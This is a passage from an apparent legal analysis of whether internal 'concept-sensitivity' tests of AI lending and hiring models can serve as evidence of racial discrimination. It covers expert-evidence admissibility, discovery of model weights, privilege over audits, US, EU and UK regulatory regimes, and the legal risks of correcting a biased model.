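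The share of positive findings that are wrong depends on how many of the tested models use race, as well as on the false-alarm rate. Suppose a procedure detects 85% of the models that use race and has a false-alarm rate of 5%. If half of 1,000 tested models use race, it will flag 425 correctly and 25 wrongly, so about 6% of its positive findings will be wrong. If only one in twenty uses race, it will flag about 43 correctly and 48 wrongly, so more than half will be wrong. A positive result is therefore more convincing when the lender also has an approval gap that applicants' finances don't explain. An expert who has run only 20 controls should also be cautious about claiming a low false-alarm rate, because a method with a rate of 14% would pass all 20 about one time in twenty.

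No recognised standard for concept-sensitivity tests specifies which layer to use, how many examples to collect or how large an effect must be to matter. Courts have more guidance on approval rates. Since *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a case about selecting grand jurors, judges have often treated a gap of more than two or three standard deviations as hard to attribute to chance. An expert can partly make up for the missing standard by writing a protocol before seeing the results, but this is still weaker than a protocol that a profession has agreed on.

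The field's acceptance of the method depends on what the expert claims. Researchers widely accept that changing part of a model's activity and rerunning the model can measure a causal effect within it, but they don't generally accept that a direction built from one collection of texts is the model's concept of race. An opposing lawyer could cite the Alan Turing Institute's warnings about linearity and choice of layer, and the expert would have to agree with them.

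*Daubert* also requires the testimony to fit the question in the case, which is a serious obstacle to the steering result in Case B. In *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician blamed his lung cancer on exposure to industrial chemicals called PCBs. His experts relied partly on studies of infant mice injected with massive doses. The Supreme Court held that the trial judge could exclude such testimony when there was "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the opinion. There is a very similar gap when an expert pushes a model forty times as far as a change of name would and then gives an opinion about ordinary applicants.

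The removal result in Case A would fit much better, because it compares the decisions actual applicants received with an altered version. With good controls, a judge could reasonably admit it, though some judges would probably still exclude it for lack of an error rate or standards. The lender in Case C would have to meet the same requirements if it offered its unchanged gap as proof that it had not discriminated.

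A judge can exclude even reliable evidence under Rule 403 if the risk of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value. The name "race direction" could mislead jurors, who may think it refers to a racist thought inside the machine. An easy precaution would be to call it "direction 1" until the expert has explained the evidence for its meaning.

### The stalled rule on machine-generated evidence

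The federal judiciary has considered a separate rule for machine-generated evidence. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* quotes the draft of Rule 707 published in August 2025. The draft would apply when a party offers such evidence "without an expert witness" and the evidence would have to meet Rule 702 if a person gave it as testimony. The machine's output would then have to meet Rule 702's four requirements. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt.

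Rule 707 would not affect a concept-sensitivity test presented by an expert, because Rule 702 already covers that. It could affect a party that submitted a sensitivity score from purchased auditing software without an expert. It probably wouldn't apply to the lender's own denials, because an applicant offers those to show what the lender did, not as a reliable opinion of her finances.

The American Bar Association opposed the rule as redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Other critics feared that it would encourage parties to offer AI evidence with no human expert to question. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this," according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Roth also suggested that the rule cover "computer-generated conclusions",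 which would describe the relevant evidence more precisely.

In May 2026, the committee decided not to advance draft Federal Rule of Evidence 707 and planned a small conference on it for the autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. A new federal rule can't take effect before 1 December of the year it goes to Congress, so the earliest date would be 1 December 2029. The delay may make little practical difference to auditors. Uslaner and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Proposed AI evidence rule highlights new challenges for federal practitioners* that a party without an expert would often struggle to show that its data are unbiased, its error rate acceptable and its process explainable. A party that submitted only a printed sensitivity score would face all three difficulties.

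### Getting access to the model

An applicant's expert first needs access to the model. In federal court, a party can demand information that is relevant, not privileged, and proportional to the needs of the case. Proportionality depends partly on the amount of money at stake, the cost of producing the information, and whether the party requesting it could get it another way. Applicants have a good argument on the last point, since internal tests require access to the model. A lender could reply that comparing approval rates and swapping names on applications are much cheaper tests and should come first.

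The plaintiffs in *Mobley* have had trouble getting even ordinary data. They asked for the group membership of the people in the data Workday had used to evaluate its models for bias. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), a discovery order, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler accepted Workday's statement that no such data existed. The plaintiffs later sought the applicant data of Workday's customers. Beeler denied that request in May 2026 because Workday did not control the data, meaning it had no legal right to obtain the data on demand. CDF Labor Law (2026) notes that under Workday's contract, each customer owns its own content.

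According to *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, the plaintiffs subpoenaed third parties, and some of them told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday instead. Beeler encouraged everyone to work out a solution.

The same reasoning could apply to a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. A lender that runs an open-weight model on its own computers has the weights and can hand them over, but one that pays to use another company's model over the internet probably has no right to demand them. The applicant would then have to subpoena the developer, which would almost certainly object that the weights are valuable trade secrets.

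A judge can order a company to disclose trade secrets in discovery and issue a protective order that limits who sees the material and what they may do with it. In software disputes, such an order often lets experts read source code on a secure computer with no internet connection and print only a few pages. That arrangement doesn't suit a test of a model's internals, because the expert has to run the model thousands of times and alter its internal activity. The order would need to allow suitable hardware and the expert's own software, and let the expert take away the results but not the model's weights.

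This is practical for a small model. At two bytes per parameter, a 12-billion-parameter model takes up 24 gigabytes and can run on one powerful workstation. For the largest commercial models, the expert would probably have to work on the developer's machines or send the developer a program to run. If the developer ran the program, the expert would need to confirm that it was run on the right model, for example by including old applications whose scores the lender had already recorded. A judge could also appoint a neutral expert to do the work.

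The model that made a disputed decision may no longer exist. Workday says the proposed classes cover six years of applications, and a company can replace its model many times in that period. Anyone who reasonably expects a lawsuit has a duty to preserve relevant evidence, so an applicant's lawyer should ask early for the weights, instructions, approval threshold and software settings. If a lender loses irreplaceable electronic evidence because it didn't take reasonable steps to preserve it, a judge can order measures to make up for the harm. But the judge can tell jurors to assume the evidence was unfavourable to the lender only if the lender meant to deprive the other side of it.

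An expert could test the closest surviving version and check how often it reproduces the old decisions. Even 98% agreement would leave 20 mismatches among the 1,000 Black applicants in Case A, equal to a third of the 60 decisions that the removal test attributes to the race direction. The expert should check whether the mismatches are mostly among those 60 people.

### Privilege over a company's own audits

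A company that has tested its model may be able to keep the results secret. In the same May 2026 order, Beeler held that attorney-client privilege covered Workday's bias-testing data, code and results. The plaintiffs argued that privilege protects conversations with lawyers, not facts or engineering work. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed* explains that Beeler distinguished raw data from a lawyer's choices about which data to compile and how to analyse it, because those choices can reveal legal thinking.

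Workday's claim of privilege was stronger because its lawyers had selected the data, the purpose was legal advice rather than ordinary business, and the company had not submitted the data to a regulator. The plaintiffs replied that Workday had given up the privilege by advertising its bias testing in an "AI Fact Sheet". Beeler disagreed because mentioning outside the lawsuit that the tests exist is different from relying on their results in court. Lin upheld the order on 24 June, two days after she allowed the newer claims to proceed.

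Workday told reporters that month that it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they don't harm protected groups, but the plaintiffs cannot see the tests. Workday would risk losing the privilege if it used the results to defend itself in court. A company also can't safely run ten secret audits and disclose only the best one, because if it deliberately discloses privileged material, a court can order it to disclose the rest on the same subject when fairness requires it.

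Privilege matters particularly for the argument that a lender who keeps using a model after a sound audit is discriminating intentionally. If the lender's lawyers designed the audit, applicants may never learn what the lender knew. Beeler did order Workday to hand over certain federal employment filings, because Workday uses its own hiring tools and the filings were relevant to whether it knew of possible disparities. Those filings might show unequal numbers, but they would not show whether a model relied on race.

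The privilege doesn't prevent an applicant's expert from testing the model independently. If the expert finds that race affects decisions, the applicant's lawyer can send the report to the lender. The lender then knows about the problem from a source it cannot keep secret. Giving the lender that knowledge may be one of the more useful things an internal test can do in an American lawsuit, though it would help later applicants more than the one who paid for it.

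### What an expert's report should contain

Federal rules require most paid expert witnesses to disclose their opinions, their reasons and the information they considered. That isn't quite enough for a concept-sensitivity test, because a party can have a private consultant try many layers and directions, then give the best combination to the expert who testifies. The other side can rarely get the consultant's work. It is safest for both sides to agree on a protocol, or for the judge to approve one, before anyone runs the test on the lender's model.

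A report on Case A that could survive a challenge would need at least the following:

1. The exact model, instructions, settings and approval threshold, with evidence that they reproduce the lender's recorded decisions.
2. The letters tested and how the expert selected them. Testing every letter avoids arguments about sampling.
3. The examples behind the race direction, the cues that the expert counted as race, and the reason for including or excluding each one.
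4. The layer and type of removal, what replaced the removed activity, and when the expert chose them.
5. The position of real applicants along the direction, so that the judge can see whether the altered model stayed within its normal range.
6. Every applicant's score and decision before and after removal, including those whose results got worse.
7. The controls for random damage, dialect, poverty and other correlates, with the number of decisions that each one changed.
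8. False-alarm and miss rates for the whole procedure, with margins of error, on models where the expert knows the right answer.
9. Results from changing the racial cues in the letters themselves, and an explanation of any disagreement with the internal test.
10. Every other version of the test that the expert ran, and enough code and data for the opposing expert to repeat the work under the protective order.

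The wording of the expert's opinion also matters. The expert could testify that "the model would have approved 60 more of the 1,000 Black applicants if its response to the listed cues had been removed, and removing a direction for neighbourhood poverty changed only five decisions," rather than that the lender denied 60 people loans because they were Black. The expert would then have evidence for every part of the statement, although the opposing lawyer could still attack the list of cues or the control for poverty.

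## What regulators ask audits to measure

An auditor working for an employer, a lender or an insurer usually has to follow a rule that a regulator wrote in advance, while an expert witness has to persuade one judge about one model. Nearly all of these rules call for a comparison of outcomes between groups, and none of the main American, European or British ones mentions a concept direction. Some are loose enough that a concept-sensitivity test could count towards compliance. A 2026 opinion attacking the federal government's own auditing rules also raises a new issue on which such a test could serve as evidence.

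### Selection rates

Four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978. The guidelines' best-known measure is the four-fifths rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). If one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally treat the difference as evidence of adverse impact, also called disparate impact.

The rule covers employment, so suppose the three lenders were employers whose models chose people to interview at the same rates. In Cases A and C, the ratio is 22 ÷ 30, or 73%, and both employers fail. In Case B it is 100%. Like other output tests, the rule can't distinguish Case A from Case C. The ratio also depends heavily on the share of people the employer selects. With rates of 90% and 82%, the gap would still be eight points, but the ratio would be 91% and the employer would pass.

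An employer that fails is supposed to validate its procedure, usually by showing that it predicts job performance. A concept-sensitivity test can't show this. A model might predict performance well and still rely on race, just as the pension fund in *Manhart* made accurate predictions by relying on sex. The Guidelines also wouldn't normally lead anyone to look inside the model in Case B, because federal agencies usually examine the parts of a selection process only if the whole process has an adverse impact.

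The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, applied that law to software in its *Title VII and AI* (2023). According to the law firm Littler, the guidance covered adverse impact but not intentional discrimination. The EEOC removed it from its website in January 2025, which made little difference to tests of a model's internals because the guidance had never called for them.

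The Guidelines may soon be withdrawn too. The National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the agency planned to issue a final rule in November 2026 rescinding them from January 2027, though such dates often slip. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The law would still require employers to prove that a test is job-related, but they would lose the standard method of doing so.

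A separate proposal would end the duty to keep records that allow analysis by race and sex. This could harm concept-sensitivity tests more than the loss of the four-fifths rule would. Without those records, an auditor can't check a race direction against applicants' recorded race or count how many people in each group a removal test affects.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In Executive Order 14281, signed in April 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority, but he didn't propose another way to measure discrimination. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* quotes the order's claim that the doctrine creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever outcomes differ.

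The Justice Department followed it in December 2025 with a rule that removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids race discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. Those regulations cover the police forces and courts that the department funds. The Supreme Court had already decided in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals can't sue to enforce such regulations. So a racial gap in a police force's risk-scoring model is no longer enough by itself to give anyone a claim under Title VI.

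The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the Equal Credit Opportunity Act against many lenders outside the banking system, has also announced in a policy statement that it will no longer pursue disparate-impact claims "in any context". With this and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's change to Regulation B, no federal regulator now asks lenders under the Act to measure approval gaps for their own sake.

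In its opinion on the Act, given to the FTC on 12 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel accepts that unequal effects may sometimes suggest intent. It adds in a footnote that a lender discriminates intentionally if it chooses a neutral characteristic because it believes the characteristic correlates with a protected one. An auditor can help show that the two characteristics correlate, but not that the lender believed they did.

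The opinion also discusses a little-noticed part of the Act that suits an internal test unusually well, because it concerns what a model does with a protected attribute. A lender may use a statistically sound credit-scoring system that considers age, provided the system doesn't assign a negative value to an elderly applicant's age. An auditor could build an age direction, move older applicants' letters along it by a realistic amount, and see whether their scores fall. The Office describes the Act as forbidding only an "explicitly" assigned negative value, which would exclude any penalty a language model learned by itself. But the word "explicitly" isn't in that part of the Act, so an applicant could reasonably argue that a learned penalty counts.

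### Disparate impact as a clue to intent

Three days earlier, the Office had published a more ambitious opinion on employment. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) answers a request from the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas. Its argument goes roughly like this:

1. The Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race, or to pressure anyone else into doing so.
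2. If employers are liable for unequal results alone, they will take race into account in order to even out the results.
3. The government therefore can't make employers liable for unequal results alone.
4. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so the statute needs a reading that avoids this problem.
5. On that reading, a disparity matters only as evidence that the employer probably discriminated on purpose.

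The last step borrows from Justice Scalia, who suggested in 2009 that disparate impact might survive as "an evidentiary tool" to "smoke out" intentional discrimination. It also follows *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court read part of the Voting Rights Act as imposing liability only when the circumstances strongly suggest intent.

The argument is weakest in its treatment of *Griggs*, the case that established disparate impact. The lower courts had found no discriminatory intent, but the Supreme Court still ruled against the employer because the absence of intent did not make its tests lawful. The Office replies that there was a serious risk of intent anyway, since the company had segregated its jobs by race and had introduced a new written test on the day Title VII took effect. That may be a good reason to doubt the lower courts' findings, but the Supreme Court did not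 rely on it.

The opinion would limit disparate-impact claims in three ways. An employer would need to show only that its practice reasonably serves a valid business purpose, and the Office presumes that ordinary selection procedures, such as aptitude tests, are related to the job. The claimant would have to prove that a specific practice caused the disparity, and also identify an alternative that causes less disparity and serves the employer equally well, including on cost.

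Concept-sensitivity tests were of little use under the old approach, in which an employer could be liable regardless of the basis for its model's decisions. Under the new approach, they could help a claimant with all three points. Suppose again that the lender in Case A is an employer choosing people to interview. The removal result traces most of the gap to something specific inside the model, rather than to differences between the applicants. Good controls would make innocent explanations, such as the model responding to poverty, less likely. The altered model, which accepts 28% of Black applicants instead of 22%, is itself an alternative practice.

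The alternative is probably the most important of the three. According to the Office of Legal Counsel, an employer's refusal to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparity permits a strong inference of pretext. An employer that had a free, equally accurate version of its model and kept the original would have some explaining to do. (Whether it could lawfully switch is a separate question.)

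Proving that the altered model is equally effective would be hard, however. In Case A, the two models disagree about at least 70 of the 2,000 applicants. If the number is exactly 70, the original model accepted ten of them and rejected the other 60. The employer has no performance records for the people it rejected. An expert could check how well each model's scores rank the 520 people the original accepted, but this would provide little evidence about the applicants only the altered model accepts, who matter most to the claim. The opinion makes the claim even harder to prove, because the inference of discrimination fails if the alternative's cost or effectiveness is "reasonably debatable".

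A model's reliance on race also doesn't establish that the employer intended to discriminate. How strongly a removal result supports a finding of intent depends on how often models come to rely on race by accident. Suppose that 5% of employers intend to discriminate, and that 90% of those have a model that relies on race. Finding such a model raises the probability of intent from 5% to about 14% if 30% of the other employers also have one, and to about 61% if 3% do.

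Nobody has measured how often models rely on a protected trait by accident, but Karvonen and Marks found sizeable gaps between demographic groups in ordinary hiring models when the prompts described a company realistically. This suggests that accidental reliance is fairly common. If it is, a removal result alone is weak evidence of intent. The evidence would be stronger if the employer had altered the model or kept using it after a sound audit revealed the reliance.

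A fair criticism of the Justice Department's opinion is that it doesn't cover unintentional discrimination, which is the kind a model is most likely to produce. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* reports a stronger objection from Regan Rush, a former Justice Department lawyer, that the opinion recognises discrimination only where somebody has confessed to it. That goes too far, because the opinion expressly allows statistics as one kind of evidence from which to infer intent.

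### Who would use the evidence

Sullivan & Cromwell's *DOJ Issues Opinion on Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026) points out that the opinion doesn't bind courts or amend Title VII. Private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims, and SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* notes that courts must still follow Supreme Court precedent. The Office also doesn't address age discrimination claims, so its reasoning doesn't cover the age claims in *Mobley v. Workday*.

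JURIST describes the opinion as not legally binding, while the National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) describes it as binding on all federal agencies. Executive agencies customarily follow the Office's opinions, so they will probably follow this one in practice.

The disagreement matters less because the EEOC had already stopped investigating on the basis of disparate impact. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports that Kalpana Kotagal, the agency's only Democratic appointee, objected to the priorities behind that decision and pointed to the "inherent biases" that AI hiring tools can contain. Part of the loss is access to evidence, because EEOC investigators can demand an employer's records before anyone files a lawsuit, whereas a rejected applicant usually has to persuade a judge that her claim is plausible before she can request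 them. The opinion makes a model's reasons more relevant, but the EEOC, the public body best placed to examine them, has stopped doing so.

Federal enforcers might still use some internal evidence. The Office insists that Title VII protects majority and minority groups equally. Lucas has encouraged white men to sue over diversity programmes they consider discriminatory, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). Karvonen and Marks found gaps that consistently favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. An EEOC investigator might well be interested in a removal test on one of those models, although the agency would still have to prove that the employer intended the preference.

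Bloomberg Government reports that labour economists have seen fewer new clients asking for broad audits in recent years. Dubravka Tosic, who analyses statistics in discrimination cases, still advises companies to collect the data, since "you can't manage what you don't measure." Employers still face private lawsuits and state law, which has moved in the opposite direction in several states.

### State and city rules

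New York City's Local Law 144 is the clearest example of a rule that prescribes a calculation. An employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. For each group, the auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. The groups are defined by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The city sets no minimum ratio, so the employer in Case A could publish its 73% and keep using the model.

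If a tool produces scores instead of decisions, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss a gap among the highest scorers. Suppose that equal numbers of men and women apply, and that 51% of the men and 49% of the women score above the median. The impact ratio is 96%. But if the employer interviews only the top tenth, made up of 13% of the men and 7% of the women, the impact ratio for interviews is 54%.

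A concept-sensitivity test can't replace either calculation, but the law sets only a minimum, so an auditor may add one. It would be useful when the published ratio is low, because the ratio doesn't show the employer what to fix.

California's rules on automated systems in employment, which took effect in October 2025, make evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a discrimination claim and to the employer's defence. This includes the quality, recency and scope of the testing, its results, and the employer's response to them. The rules don't prescribe a calculation. Employers must keep data from these systems for four years.

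These are probably the American employment rules that best fit a concept-sensitivity test. They don't restrict testing to outcomes, and most of the controls for a sound internal test affect its quality or scope. But an employer couldn't gain much from a single test in which removing the concept left the gap between groups unchanged, since a weak test is poor evidence under the same standard. A sound test that found reliance on race would count against an employer that ignored the result. The rules also define a proxy as a characteristic closely correlated with a protected one. In Tschantz's terms, this is a definition by capacity, so the correlation doesn't need to explain why the model uses the characteristic.

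New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules in December 2025 that cover housing and credit as well as employment, and apply to automated tools. If the lenders in Cases A and C operated there, applicants could challenge the eight-point gap without proving intent. The lender would then have to justify its model, and the parties could dispute whether a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose. A removal test could supply such an alternative in Case A but not in Case C, where an applicant would do better to propose leaving particular facts out of the letters.

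Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024 that covers lending as well as employment. As passed, it requires companies that use AI for important decisions to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, defined to include both unequal treatment and unequal impact. They must also assess each system's risks, but the law sets no formula for this, so an internal test could be part of the assessment. In 2025 the legislature postponed the law's effective date from February to 30 June 2026, amid pressure to rewrite it. A lender should check the current text before relying on any description of the 2024 version.

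### Insurance rules that look for proxies

Insurance regulators have come closest to asking why a model treats groups differently. Insurers increasingly use outside data, such as shopping records and credit history, and regulators worry that these data act as a proxy for race.

Colorado's insurance division circulated a draft testing rule for life insurers in 2023. The insurer would estimate each applicant's race from their name and address, then check whether approval rates differed by race after allowing for legitimate factors. If the gap was statistically significant and at least five percentage points, the insurer would then test which outside variables contributed to it.

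The second stage works for a model with a list of variables, but a model that reads letters has only one input. An auditor could treat concept directions as the variables and remove those for race, neighbourhood poverty and dialect one at a time. This would follow the purpose of the draft rule, though an insurer would need the regulator to agree that a direction counts as a variable. The race estimates would also add error, because a name and an address often point to the wrong group.

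In a 2024 letter, New York's financial regulator told insurers not to use outside data or AI systems unless they can establish that these don't serve as proxies for protected classes in a way that leads to unlawful discrimination. Its suggested measures include ratios of outcomes and "drivers of disparity", the variables that cause different outcomes for different groups. The letter mentions sensitivity analysis as one way to find these variables.

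A concept-sensitivity test is a kind of sensitivity analysis, so an insurer could plausibly offer one. The insurer would still need the outcome ratios, and would have to explain the test result to a regulator who expects each driver to be a named variable, such as a credit score. As in European direct discrimination cases, the most persuasive report would use the concept's direction in the model to find the words that matter and then test those words.

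### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness, and many systems used in hiring, as high-risk. Article 10 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to examine its training, validation and testing data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures against them. A concept-sensitivity test examines the trained model rather than the data, so it wouldn't satisfy Article 10 by itself. It could show which biases in the data had affected the model, which would help the provider decide what to correct.

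Article 9 leaves more room for concept-sensitivity tests. Providers must test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they set beforehand. A lender's supplier could measure the share of decisions that change when the race direction is removed, and set a limit of 1%. The model in Case A would fail, because at least 3.5% of its decisions change. Setting the limit in advance makes it harder for the supplier to pick a convenient one later. But the Act doesn't require the supplier to choose a metric of this kind.

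These duties don't apply yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products.

To check a race direction, an auditor needs to know applicants' race, which European data-protection law treats as especially sensitive. In its original form, Article 10 allows providers of high-risk systems to process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, restrict access, and delete the data once they have corrected the bias. The Commission's proposal for the amendment would extend the permission to other AI systems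 and to the companies that use them, which would help a lender that bought its model. Sex and age aren't in the sensitive category, so an audit for bias on those grounds faces fewer obstacles.

Concept-sensitivity tests can make it harder to argue that processing real applicants' data is necessary. An auditor can build a race direction from invented texts, so a data-protection authority might conclude that nobody needs the real data. The best answer is that a direction built this way can actually represent dialect or class, and checking for this requires real letters with recorded race. The duty to delete these records is another problem, because another expert may later need them to repeat the test. Measuring how far each letter lies along a race direction also amounts to guessing each applicant's race, which may itself count as processing sensitive data.

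Regulators will have better access to models than most claimants do. A national authority can see a high-risk system's documentation and data sets. It can also demand the source code if this is necessary to check compliance and other methods have proved insufficient. Bodies that protect fundamental rights can ask for technical testing when the documentation isn't enough to show whether a system discriminates. These powers could allow an authority to request a test of a model's internals, although the Act doesn't specify whether "source code" includes the model's weights.

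### British guidance

Britain has no equivalent statute. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data-protection regulator, treats discrimination by AI as a question of fairness under data-protection law. It warns in its guidance that removing protected characteristics from the data isn't enough to prevent discrimination, because other information can stand in for them. It discusses statistical measures of fairness but doesn't require any particular one or treat meeting one as proof of compliance with equality law. A lender could include both a concept-sensitivity test and a comparison of outcomes in the risk assessment that data-protection law requires for its model.

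In a 2024 report on AI recruitment tools, the regulator criticised some that inferred candidates' sex and ethnicity from their names. It considered these inferences too unreliable for monitoring bias, and in some cases nobody had told the candidates about them. An auditor who infers race from applicants' letters could face the same criticism, so it would be safer to ask applicants their race and explain why.

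The Equality and Human Rights Commission's guidance is mainly for public bodies, which have a legal duty to consider how their decisions affect equality. The Commission tells them to assess an AI system's likely effects on different groups before using it and to keep monitoring it afterwards. The duty can require a public body to question its supplier. In the *Bridges* case (2020), a Welsh police force broke the duty by failing to check whether its facial-recognition software was biased. A council could reasonably ask a supplier for the results of an internal test, but the duty doesn't cover private lenders.

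| Regime | Required measure | Model access | Fit with a concept-sensitivity test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 employee-selection guidelines | Ratio of selection rates; validation if it falls below four-fifths | None for the ratio | Ignored |
| 2023 EEOC guidance on AI (withdrawn) | Adverse impact of the tool | None | Ignored |
| Executive Order 14281 and the 2025 Title VI rule | None | None | No measure to satisfy; could support a claim of intent |
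| June 2026 opinion on Title VII | Specific cause, equally effective alternative and strong inference of intent | Not specified | Could supplement all three, but weak on intent |
| June 2026 opinion on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Evidence of intent | Not specified | Supplements evidence about people; could test for an age penalty |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Impact ratios by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations | None | Permitted as an addition |
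| California employment rules | No set measure; quality, scope and results of testing are relevant | Not specified | Could count as anti-bias testing |
| New Jersey disparate-impact rules | Unequal effect, justification and alternatives | Not specified | Could help identify an alternative |
| Colorado AI law, as passed in 2024 | Assessment of discrimination risks, with no set formula | Not specified | Could supplement the assessment |
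| Colorado draft insurance test (2023) | Gap in outcomes, then the variables behind it | Inputs and outputs | Could replace missing variables if the regulator agreed |
| New York insurance letter (2024) | Outcome measures and drivers of disparity | Depends on the method | Supplements; closest to what the regulator suggests |
| EU AI Act | Examination of data for bias; testing against preset metrics | Provider has access; authorities can demand data and sometimes source code | Supplements Article 10; could serve as a metric under Article 9 |
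| British data-protection guidance | Assessment of risks and fairness, with no set metric | Not specified | Supplements |
| British equality guidance | Public bodies' assessment and monitoring of effects on groups | Depends on the supplier | Supplements |

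## Legal consequences of acting on a positive result

If the lender in Case A accepts a sound audit's finding that its model relies on race, it can keep the model, replace it, retrain it or remove the race direction. If it keeps the model, applicants it later turns down can cite the audit as evidence of intent to discriminate. If it changes the model to stop Black applicants from losing loans, a white applicant might argue that the change itself is racial discrimination. American courts have considered this argument mostly in cases about exams, university admissions and voting districts.

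### The discarded exam

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. On the captain's exam, 64% of white candidates passed, compared with 37.5% of Black candidates and 37.5% of Hispanic candidates. No Black candidate ranked high enough to compete for any vacant post. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. White and Hispanic firefighters who had expected promotion then sued for disparate treatment.

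They won by five votes to four. The Court held that the city had acted because of race, however good its aims. An employer may do that only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The Court chose this standard as a compromise because requiring certainty of a violation would bring voluntary compliance to a "near standstill", while accepting a good-faith fear might lead employers to adopt quotas in all but name.

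A gap in results alone is far from a strong basis in evidence. New Haven's pass rates easily failed the four-fifths rule, but the city also needed strong evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job, or that it was refusing an equally valid alternative with less disparity. The lender in Case A would be better placed than New Haven, because its edited model could be such an alternative if it predicts defaults as well as the original model does.

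The lender also needs a disparate-impact law to fear. A mortgage lender has the Fair Housing Act. If it made car loans instead, then on federal regulators' current reading of the law it would have no such liability to avoid and no defence of this kind. The regulators' retreat from disparate impact therefore weakens a lender's justification for correcting its model as well as an applicant's claim. (*Ricci* interpreted Title VII, so a court would first have to extend it to lending.)

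Two parts of the *Ricci* opinion help a lender that wants to correct its model. The Court said that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. It also stressed the expectations of firefighters who had prepared for the test, such as Frank Ricci, who said he had studied for 8 to 13 hours a day. Loan applicants don't prepare for a model in this way. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* suggests reading *Ricci* as a rule against upsetting such expectations, which would let a company change a model already in use as long as the change affected only future applicants.

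A lender that leaves its model unchanged might also cite *Ricci*. The Court said that if New Haven used the test results and was then sued for disparate impact, the city could answer that discarding them would have been disparate treatment. The lender could similarly argue that correcting its model would have been disparate treatment. That argument works only if the correction would in fact have been disparate treatment, and it is no defense to a claim that the model itself treats people differently by race.

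### Admissions and voting districts

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions at public and private universities. The Court relied on that decision in *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) for the rule that only two interests can justify racial discrimination by a government. One is preventing serious dangers in prisons, such as race riots. The other is remedying specific, identified discrimination that violated the Constitution or a statute.

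Louisiana drew a second majority-Black congressional district after a federal judge found that its previous map probably violated the Voting Rights Act. On 29 April 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the new map by six votes to three. It had adopted a new reading of the Act that focused on intent, and under that reading the Act had never required the second district. The Court called the state's attempt to satisfy the judge "understandable" but still held it unconstitutional. A public agency that changed a model because an auditor told it to would have a weaker excuse, since Louisiana was responding to a federal judge.

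Both decisions rest on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, so neither directly governs a private mortgage lender. But the Court in *Ricci* borrowed its standard from constitutional cases, and judges could do so again. Banks and colleagues warn that courts could view an employer as discriminating if it retrained or replaced a screening model to narrow a racial gap. They argue that, under the logic of *Callais*, only an effort to counter intentional discrimination would justify considering race.

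If a state housing agency corrected the model in Case A and the correction counted as racial discrimination, the agency would have to justify it by identifying earlier unlawful discrimination. The removal test identifies at least 60 denials, but these may not have been unlawful if nobody intended to discriminate. If the agency argued that they were unlawful, the rejected applicants could quote that argument in their own lawsuits. The agency would avoid this problem if removing a race direction did not count as discrimination.

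### Networks trained for equal outcomes

A common retraining method penalises the model whenever its approval rates differ between groups. The finished model doesn't receive anyone's race or sex, so researchers have often claimed it can't commit disparate treatment.

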